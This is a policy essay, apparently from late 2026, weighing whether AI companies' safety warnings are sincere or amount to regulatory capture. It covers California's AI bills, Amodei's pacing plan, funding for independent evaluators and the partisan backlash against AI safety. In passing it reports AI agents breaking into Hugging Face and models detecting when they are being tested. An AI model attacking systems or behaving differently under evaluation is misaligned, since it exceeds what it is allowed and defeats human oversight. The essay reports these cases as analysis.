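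### Cheap and costly warnings

A warning is more informative if a company that saw no danger would not give it. Suppose the publicity from a warning is worth $20 million. A blog post costs almost nothing, so the company gains by publishing one whether or not its model is dangerous. Holding the model back for three months might cost $100 million in lost revenue. A company that saw no danger would not spend $100 million to gain $20 million, but one that expected to lose more than $80 million from an accident would. Delaying the release is therefore stronger evidence than a blog post that the company believes its model is dangerous.

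Withholding a model is good evidence that a company believes its own warning only if the company loses real revenue by doing so. It gives up little if the model is unfinished or too expensive to run, and it may still sell access to a few large customers. The developers that withheld models in 2026 also got headlines for doing so. The inference also depends on the company having to pay for an accident. If most of the damage would fall on other people, a company may stay silent about a real danger, so outsiders should not take its silence as reassurance.

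Individuals can also make financial sacrifices. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, and that Coxon probably gave up millions. These sacrifices make it very unlikely that either man was advertising his former employer. They are evidence of sincerity, but someone can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. Hubinger has made no such sacrifice. This is no reason to think him insincere, but his listeners have to rely more on his arguments.

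Details that other people can check help readers judge whether a warning is accurate, which is a separate question from whether the company is sincere. If a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% and humanity survives the decade, nobody will know whether the estimate was too high. But a company that reports flaws in a named program can be proved wrong within days. Mozilla's engineers could confirm that Anthropic's model had found real flaws in Firefox because they had to repair them. In a useful warning, the company states what the model did, how often it succeeded, whether its safeguards were on and how an older model performed on the same task. If publishing the method would help an attacker, the company can show it to trusted testers first.

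Those testers need access to the model itself, enough time to repeat the work, and an income that does not depend on the result. If they find the same danger, the company's motive for announcing it hardly matters. They must also be free to publish that they did not find it, which would be a good reason to lower the estimate of the danger and perhaps to release the model sooner.

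## Would safety rules mainly protect the largest companies?

A law that made every developer pay for independent testing would hurt small companies more than large ones. Many opponents of AI safety laws therefore suspect the leading companies of asking for regulation to keep competitors out. The theory is sound, but most of the largest AI companies fought California's first major safety bill, and the law that followed puts its heaviest duties on developers with large revenues. Critics have stronger grounds for complaining that the companies have too much influence over who checks them.

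### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, whereas people had usually assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, fixed prices, measures against substitute products, or limits on new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let anyone start a new major American airline since its creation in 1938.

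Industries win such favours because the gains go to a few companies while the losses are spread across many people. Suppose a rule that keeps out a new airline earns four existing airlines $50 million each and costs each of 100 million passengers $5. The passengers lose $500 million and the airlines gain only $200 million, but the airlines will hire lobbyists, while few passengers will write a letter to save $5.

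*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect the same in AI. The technology changes quickly, and a few companies hold most of the resources and know far more about it than officials do. Legislators who recognise their own ignorance ask for expert help, and much of the expertise belongs to the companies they want to regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that this can happen without corruption. It also points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, among others. These groups could try to capture an AI regulator too, and they would want it to be strict.

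### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

Many proposed safety duties impose fixed costs, which stay about the same however much a company sells. In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for federal law that would require developers of the most advanced models to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A risk report takes about as long to write for a model with 1,000 users as for one with 100 million.

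Suppose, with invented figures, that such duties cost any developer $20 million a year.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost of compliance | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | 0.1% |
| $500 million | $20 million | 4% |
| $50 million | $20 million | 40% |

Safety rules that cost every developer $20 million would barely affect the largest, but the smallest would probably close or never start. If legislators exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, the smallest pay nothing. One extra dollar of revenue could then cost a company at the threshold $20 million, but this is a smaller problem, and legislators can reduce it by phasing the duties in.

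Having to get a licence can hurt small companies more than paperwork does. A start-up with enough cash for nine months loses a third of it if it has to wait three months for permission to sell its product, while a large company can keep selling its older products. Rules on access can also favour established firms. If a developer may offer its strongest model only to approved customers, and most of those are large companies, their smaller competitors have to use weaker models.

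### Two different charges

People who complain of capture in AI often mean one of two things. Some accuse AI companies of using safety arguments to get rules that keep out competitors. Others accuse them of taking control of safety research and oversight, so that the industry would in effect police itself.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. He also called Amodei's proposals of November 2026 regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). After several companies' leaders called for limits on the same day, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies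 might just want to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

Vice President JD Vance said in September 2026 that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", as TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported. It is odd enough for a company to ask for regulation to justify looking for a hidden advantage. But a company would also ask for regulation if it feared its own product and feared losing ground by slowing down alone.

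The charge that the AI industry wants to police itself comes from people who mostly want stricter rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he says, but objects that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers cited its February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

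The statement's signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. They could agree that Anthropic should not be trusted as the careful company but wanted opposite responses. People who believe safety rules shield large companies from competition will usually want fewer rules, or rules that apply only to the largest companies, while those who believe the industry polices itself will want the government to take over. Noah (2026) takes this second position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calling President Trump a fool for thinking no regulation is necessary and warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

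The statement also shows that AI safety advocates do not simply lobby for Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's political arm had co-sponsored California's first major safety bill, which Anthropic at first declined to support.

### Who fought over California's laws

That bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that no model had clearly reached when legislators debated the bill in 2024. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and they could have been taken to court for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, though they would be expected to support it if safety laws protected them from competitors. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it.

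Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, and the bill's author accepted many of them, dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is evidence that Anthropic had influence, but the changes weakened the bill for every developer it covered and did not raise the barrier for newcomers.

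Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was nearly the opposite of the claim that safety rules protect large companies from competition.

A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI had urged the governor to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements, which would have spared OpenAI a separate set of duties. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million face its heaviest duties, such as publishing a detailed safety framework.

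Amodei has used this exemption to answer Sacks. He cites both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that spare smaller companies, according to a Lawfare analysis of his policy positions. He has also said that it would make no sense for Anthropic to damage start-ups, because they are among its most important customers. This second argument is weaker, because the start-ups likely to fall under a law on advanced models are those that train their own large models and so compete with Anthropic. A customer that builds an accounting program on Claude would probably not be covered.

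Political spending is also evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole wants safety rules. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light, uniform national rules. By comparison, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

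Those who see safety rules as a moat can reply that Anthropic may be seeking an advantage for itself alone. It already pays for extensive testing, so a law requiring everyone to test would raise its competitors' costs more than its own. Karpf makes this argument, writing that Anthropic calls only for regulation that gives it a comparative advantage. The argument is plausible, and the other companies' opposition does not refute it. But the companies with the most to lose from such a law would be OpenAI, Google and Meta, which are already well established.

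### Where the line falls

Exemptions protect small developers only if legislators draw them well and keep them up to date. In October 2026, Sacks complained about a new bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, the builders of the most advanced models. But the bill defined a frontier model as any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and he predicted that this definition would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

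This objection is specific, and arithmetic supports it. The line is ten times lower than California's, and the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by June 2025. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years, and modest-sized companies will cross a line that only the largest could reach when legislators drew it. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would solve most of the problem, as would a duty to revise the line every year. Sacks's objection is therefore a reason to amend the bill, and someone who accepted it could still support the rest.

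However, a developer with 30 employees could in principle produce a model as dangerous as a large company's, for instance by training it more efficiently, and an exemption based on revenue would leave that model untested. Legislators could avoid choosing between safety and competition by having a government laboratory test small developers' models at taxpayers' expense, so that the cost of testing would not keep newcomers out of the market.

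### What research on industry influence has found

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences US regulation. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described direct advocacy, and 10 described the capture of academic research, for example through funding.

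Seventeen expert interviews are evidence of which dangers informed people see, but not of how much influence the companies have. Still, the experts' answers suggest a different problem from the usual "moat" argument, in which companies obtain burdensome rules to keep out competitors. A company that prefers no law, or a weak one, can capture policy by getting a strong bill weakened. Much the same happened to SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it.

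Other researchers examine how companies influence what counts as safety. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies' own tests and training methods can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and the loss of skills as neglected risks of AI, argues that a few corporations' control of generative AI affects how everyone else understands its safety. That may be one reason most of the frameworks Silva studied from leading developers leave out discrimination.

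### Amodei's plan to slow down

The current test of both charges is a plan that Amodei published in two essays. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had thought this pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

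At the end of November, he turned this into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five elements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
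- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability without matching gains in safety.

The waiting period restricts research, so a company could still sell a new model during those 60 to 90 days. It is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

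According to Karpf, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who lead rival companies, both responded favourably to the September essay. In December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Terry's claim in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" is therefore hard to accept as an account of how the other leading developers responded.

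Support from OpenAI and Google weakens Karpf's claim that the plan favours Anthropic over the rest of the industry, but not the suspicion that it favours all the leading companies over everyone else.

### Who would gain from the plan

The waiting period itself would mostly burden the leader. Suppose one company finishes a record-breaking model in January and a competitor finishes an equally capable one in March. Without the rule, only the leader's researchers can use such a model for those two months. With a 60-day wait, the leader cannot use its model for research until March. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, the competitor does not have to wait, because its model only matches one that already exists. Both companies then start in March, and the leader has lost its advantage. A start-up far behind them would not be affected.

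Other parts of the plan could help large companies. With hundreds of people working on safety, Anthropic could show "matching gains" more easily than a young company that had just reached the frontier. Licensed testers may be scarce, and large companies could book them in advance. Amodei also wants to keep strict controls on advanced chip exports to China. Whatever the security case for these controls, they hold back some of his company's strongest foreign competitors.

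Much therefore depends on how a law would define "at or near the frontier". Congress already has a bill to work from, the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes. The bill covers transparency and independent evaluation for advanced models. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. That was seven weeks before Amodei's first essay, so he did not start the demand for such rules.

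Some safety advocates think the plan is far too weak. Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in a forecasting group's model of how AI speeds up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous AI system, which is slightly worse. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would cause a 37-day delay in the same model. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how much AI contributes to research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

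If they are right, the plan is closer to the kind of capture that Wei's experts feared than to a moat. A mild rule would let the leading companies appear responsible without giving up much. However, Anthropic has also taken a more expensive step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This partly answers TechRadar's complaint in September that no company would name a model that would arrive later because of the new caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously see the delay as a sacrifice, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

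### The risk of a cartel

Sacks's best argument is that the agreement between companies could create a cartel. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies they could slow down if they wished, but should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products because such agreements usually raise prices. Companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly could each spend less on computing while charging the same, and customers would get worse products than under competition. Amodei's promise that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" does not dispel this suspicion.

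Sacks's alternative was for the companies to agree not to build superintelligence, which he called the easiest way not to build it, but that agreement might be unlawful without some legal protection. A company that slowed down on its own would lose customers to any that did not. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid both problems, because the companies would not need a private agreement. People outside the industry have also asked for coordination. A week before Amodei's first essay, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the leading developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

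Sacks also accused the companies of wanting an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. This does not fit the November essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that AI regulation should not weaken liability and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, whereas a company seeking legal protection would want it to override stricter state laws. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", agrees with Amodei on both points.

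Liability is also a poor safeguard on its own. A company worth $1 billion that causes $10 billion of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. The problem is worst for small developers, the same companies that exemptions would release from testing.

### Who pays the inspectors

Amodei himself gives a good reason for outside oversight. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a sentence singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). Amodei proposes bringing in evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

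Karpf replies that bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large fees from it. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, many will eventually apply for jobs there, which gives them a reason not to offend the company. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

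Sacks has also questioned METR's independence, so people who want much more regulation and people who want much less share this doubt. METR has published at least one finding that could embarrass Anthropic, namely that AI was helping the company improve its models nearly twice as fast. But investors may have welcomed that finding, so it is weak evidence of METR's independence.

Amodei's November proposals partly meet the objection, since the law would require testing and let the testers block a model. Anthropic's June framework also requires that evaluators have no financial ties to the developer, and it includes a system for rating and assigning them so that companies cannot choose the most lenient. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to give evaluators enough funding and access. Until a law passes, however, Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and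 can end the arrangement, so Gyges's point about authority still holds. A law also would not quickly increase the number of qualified evaluators, most of whom know one another from the same small field.

Bank supervision is a partial model for funding AI evaluators. American banks pay for much of their own supervision through compulsory fees. But they used to have some choice between federal supervisors, which gave a supervisor that depended on fees a reason to be lenient. In 2007, shortly before the financial crisis, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a supervisor with a reputation for leniency. A compulsory levy on AI developers could pay for government-assigned evaluators, and if the levy rose with revenue, small developers would not face the fixed cost that worries Sacks.

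## How did rejecting AI safety become a partisan position?

Legislators can check Sacks's arguments about computing thresholds and cartels. In September 2026, however, he and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest warnings about AI were a "psyop" (psychological operation), which is a claim about the people giving the warnings. Within days, President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and Pentagon officials blamed effective altruism. Rejecting AI safety became the Republican leadership's position that month, but many Republican legislators disagree, and voters in both parties are concerned about the pace of AI.

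### From an internet movement to government policy

Accelerationists began gathering on Twitter in 2022 under the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism". They argued that technology and free markets solve more problems than they cause, and that a government or company with sole control of AI would be more dangerous than AI itself. Many added "e/acc" to their account names, so readers could see which side a person was on before reading their posts. The best-known account, Beff Jezos, belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who had founded an AI hardware company.

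Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Delay can lead to deaths, but Andreessen's argument leaves out the deaths that testing could prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a medical model would save 1,000 people a month, so that two months of testing would lead to 2,000 deaths. If the model also had a 1% chance of causing an accident that killed a million people, and testing would halve that chance, the same delay would prevent 5,000 deaths on average.

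Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among its enemies, which groups AI safety with AI ethics despite the dispute between the two fields. He wrote that these enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, though in an essay that June he had called the AI-risk movement a cult.

The dispute became partisan in 2024. Andreessen endorsed Trump that July, and the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. But the parties were not yet neatly divided, since California's Democratic governor vetoed the state's safety bill in September 2024.

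In February 2025, Vice President Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He added that some safety concerns still mattered, and that governments should be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules. Someone who agreed with this could still change their mind about a particular model after seeing a bad test result.

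### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts on X. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had worked there for four months and would have received his shares after six. Coxon told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a slowdown would probably make those less valuable.

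His comments about Anthropic were milder than the headlines. He had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared companies under pressure to race would "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. The easiest of his claims to check was that models detect when they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues had already described in February as a growing problem.

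Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views on X by the evening of 9 September. Johnston puts the figure at 173 million by 25 September and cites Blue Rose Research polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year.

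Other researchers had resigned over safety without provoking the kind of reaction that followed Coxon's resignation. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and the company's mathematical breakthroughs had made such a reaction more likely. He writes that Coxon was "totally unaware of what was going to come".

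### Trump's "hoax" posts

On Sunday 13 September, Trump still accepted that the country could have guardrails. On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and called the panic part of a "sick conspiracy" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He also phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Over the speaker, Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

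Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, backed him. The question is fair, but its premise that regulation would ruin the companies is hard to reconcile with Sacks's earlier charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic. Companies can hardly be seeking profit through rules that would bankrupt them. Their leaders may instead fear the product, or expect the final rules to be much milder than Trump supposes.

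Trump listed fears about AI alongside climate change, the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia, and his two impeachments. Most Americans took sides on those subjects long ago. Supporters who consider them hoaxes can dismiss the warnings about AI as another hoax without learning anything about AI, and opponents can accept the warnings because Trump rejects them.

He also gave a reason unrelated to hoaxes, which is that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China. This objection to delay is stronger against a halt of several years than against a few weeks of testing.

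### Effective altruism as a hostile label

In the same week, a Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks included groups linked to effective altruism in what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

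Effective altruism was an easy target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about 69% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. Some have argued for open borders. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the movement's most famous supporter until his fraud conviction.

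Officials are right that the movement helped to build the AI safety field. Scribner notes that its donors and members were prominent among Anthropic's early funders and staff, although neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. But in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to the movement, reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI, which opponents of American AI would be unlikely to do. The label is also a poor fit for some of the people giving warnings. Elon Musk, who in September endorsed slowing the most advanced AI development, spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024.

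A report by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against internet censorship, criticizes people in AI safety for associations that have little to do with AI. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects that the chief executive of METR, which measures what AI models can do, has advocated open borders. It also objects that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its money from the federal government. The report adds that some AI safety experts used to work on disinformation, and compares the field to the early "censorship industry". Someone who distrusts these people has a reason to keep them from gaining power over what others may say. But the chief executive's opinion of immigration law has no bearing on whether METR's measurements are right, which another laboratory could check by repeating them.

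### How "doomer" and "psyop" replace an answer

A "doomer" is someone who expects disaster. People who use the word as an insult attribute a person's worry to something like a gloomy temperament or membership of a cult, and they can then skip the question of whether there is anything to worry about. Even if they are right about why the person worries, the worry may still be justified.

Calling a warning a psyop is a stronger accusation than calling it marketing, because it means somebody designed the message to manipulate the public. *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (Pinsker, 2026) applied the term to "AI doomerism" the day after Trump's posts. Sacks and his co-hosts linked their version of the accusation to the coming elections and to the threat open-source AI poses to the leading companies. As with the marketing charge, a believer can take almost anything as confirmation. If a hundred more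 researchers repeat the warning, the believer can conclude that the operation is bigger than it seemed.

Some critics who are contemptuous of AI-safety arguments still try to rebut them. The newsletter From the New World describes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, as "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality". Its writer thought the scenario deserved "derisive tweets" more than a rebuttal, but he wrote a rebuttal anyway to teach readers how new technologies spread. A safety advocate can respond to his argument about how technologies spread and ignore the remark about mental illness.

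Safety advocates also use labels for their critics. Someone who only calls a critic an industry shill suggests a motive for the critic's claim without addressing whether the claim is true.

### Johnston's study of the backlash

Johnston tried to find out who was spreading these attacks. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that had helped promote the story. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. People had made versions of these points for years, but all nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Amodei's September essay probably explains much of the attention to METR.

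According to Johnston, an overlapping group of accounts with ties to industry and government produced or amplified much of the material. It included:

- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with industry backing
- Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that does not disclose its donors
- Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work
- the White House
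- *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts

He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, such as Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger.

This is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest took part in the backlash, but weaker evidence that they caused it. Johnston chose the accounts because they had joined in. If 15 out of 50 such accounts had links to the industry, a reader would need to know how common similar links were among accounts that defended Coxon and among those that ignored him to interpret that number. His search also started from the attacks, so it could not show what share of all posts about AI were attacks.

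Johnston also did not test whether the accounts were working together. A sudden rise in posts after a huge news story would be expected even if people were acting separately. Shared drafts, payments or near-identical wording would be better evidence of coordination. He had reported something closer to this in January, in Johnston (2026), *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. More than a dozen conservative influencers had published suspiciously similar posts against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and he took the similarities as a hint of a coordinated effort.

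Johnston's categories also mix insults, such as "doomer cult", with arguments, such as the claim that liability law is enough, which is an ordinary policy position even if a weak one. He has a side in the dispute himself, as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for more accountability from AI companies. He says openly that the accusation of running a campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

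### Was the resignation itself a campaign?

Ben Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI and helped to popularise the term. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruist movement before he worked on a leading model, joined the industry to change it from inside, and timed his departure with the movement's help. Goertzel thinks the public has the story backwards, because it is usually told as that of a programmer who became frightened by what he was building.

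As evidence, Goertzel cites Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology, which has reportedly received effective altruist grants. He also cites a $20,159 scholarship that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, gave Coxon in 2022, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point", because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers service linked to effective altruism, has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and influence them from within, and that Coxon told *Time* he hoped to keep explaining the dangers to the public.

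If the scholarship is real, it shows that Coxon worried about the far future before he joined OpenAI. His years in the industry are then a weaker independent reason for alarm, because he may have arrived expecting to find danger. The scholarship does not show that anyone planned his resignation. Thousands of people could also read a careers service's public advice and still make up their own minds. Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI helping to train the kind of model he now warns about.

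The more direct evidence concerns DEY., a public relations firm that represents several prominent safety advocates. On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires posted that unnamed sources had told it DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied the post to a conservative forum, and Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, presented the report as proof.

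Someone whose post has reached 100 million screens might well hire help with interviews afterwards, so that would not be suspicious in itself. But a false denial would be a good reason to distrust Coxon's account of how he left. Pirate Wires also said that DEY. had booked Nate Soares, another well-known advocate, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. That would suggest the firm knew about the announcement in advance, but this claim rests on one anonymous source.

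Goertzel calls Coxon's fears "heartfelt" and does not question his technical ability. Goertzel disagrees with both the arguments about superintelligence and the tactics, and he has a stake in the outcome because a slowdown could restrict his work. Even if he is right about every detail, good publicity explains only why so many people heard the warning.

### The money on both sides

Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, makes a broader charge. It describes a "premeditated effort" by a network of campaign funds, charities, research groups and advocates to win public support for a slowdown imposed by the government. Premeditation is normal in politics, and both sides have plenty of it. The election money is the easiest part to document, because American campaign funds have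 to report it. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, collected these figures shortly before the midterm elections:

| Fund | Aim | Money reported by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation of AI | $28.4 million spent, over $20 million left |
| Tomorrow Together | AI safety | $4 million of spending announced |
| Public First, backed by Anthropic | AI safety | $3 million more to a group supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety bills |
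| Guardrails Alliance | AI safety | $1.65 million in new donations, $1.2 million spent against candidates whom Leading the Future supports |

Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, and Greg Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI staff objected. Hashim concludes that the safety side is willing to outspend it. The figures are not enough to establish this, because Leading the Future's total covers more than a year while some of the others are single gifts. They also omit foundation grants to research and advocacy groups, which account for most effective altruist spending. Hashim once worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so readers may want to check his interpretation, but the sums come largely from official filings.

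### Rejection on the left

Some people on the left dismiss the same warnings as industry hype, including Seymour in his Jacobin article and Emily Bender in her comments. Johnston also found a few left-wing accounts, including commentator Jim Stewartson's, among those attacking AI safety in September. Like Trump, these critics think the public should ignore talk of extinction, but he thinks the warnings would damage a great American industry, while they think the warnings make it look more impressive than it is. Most of these critics also want stricter rules for AI companies.

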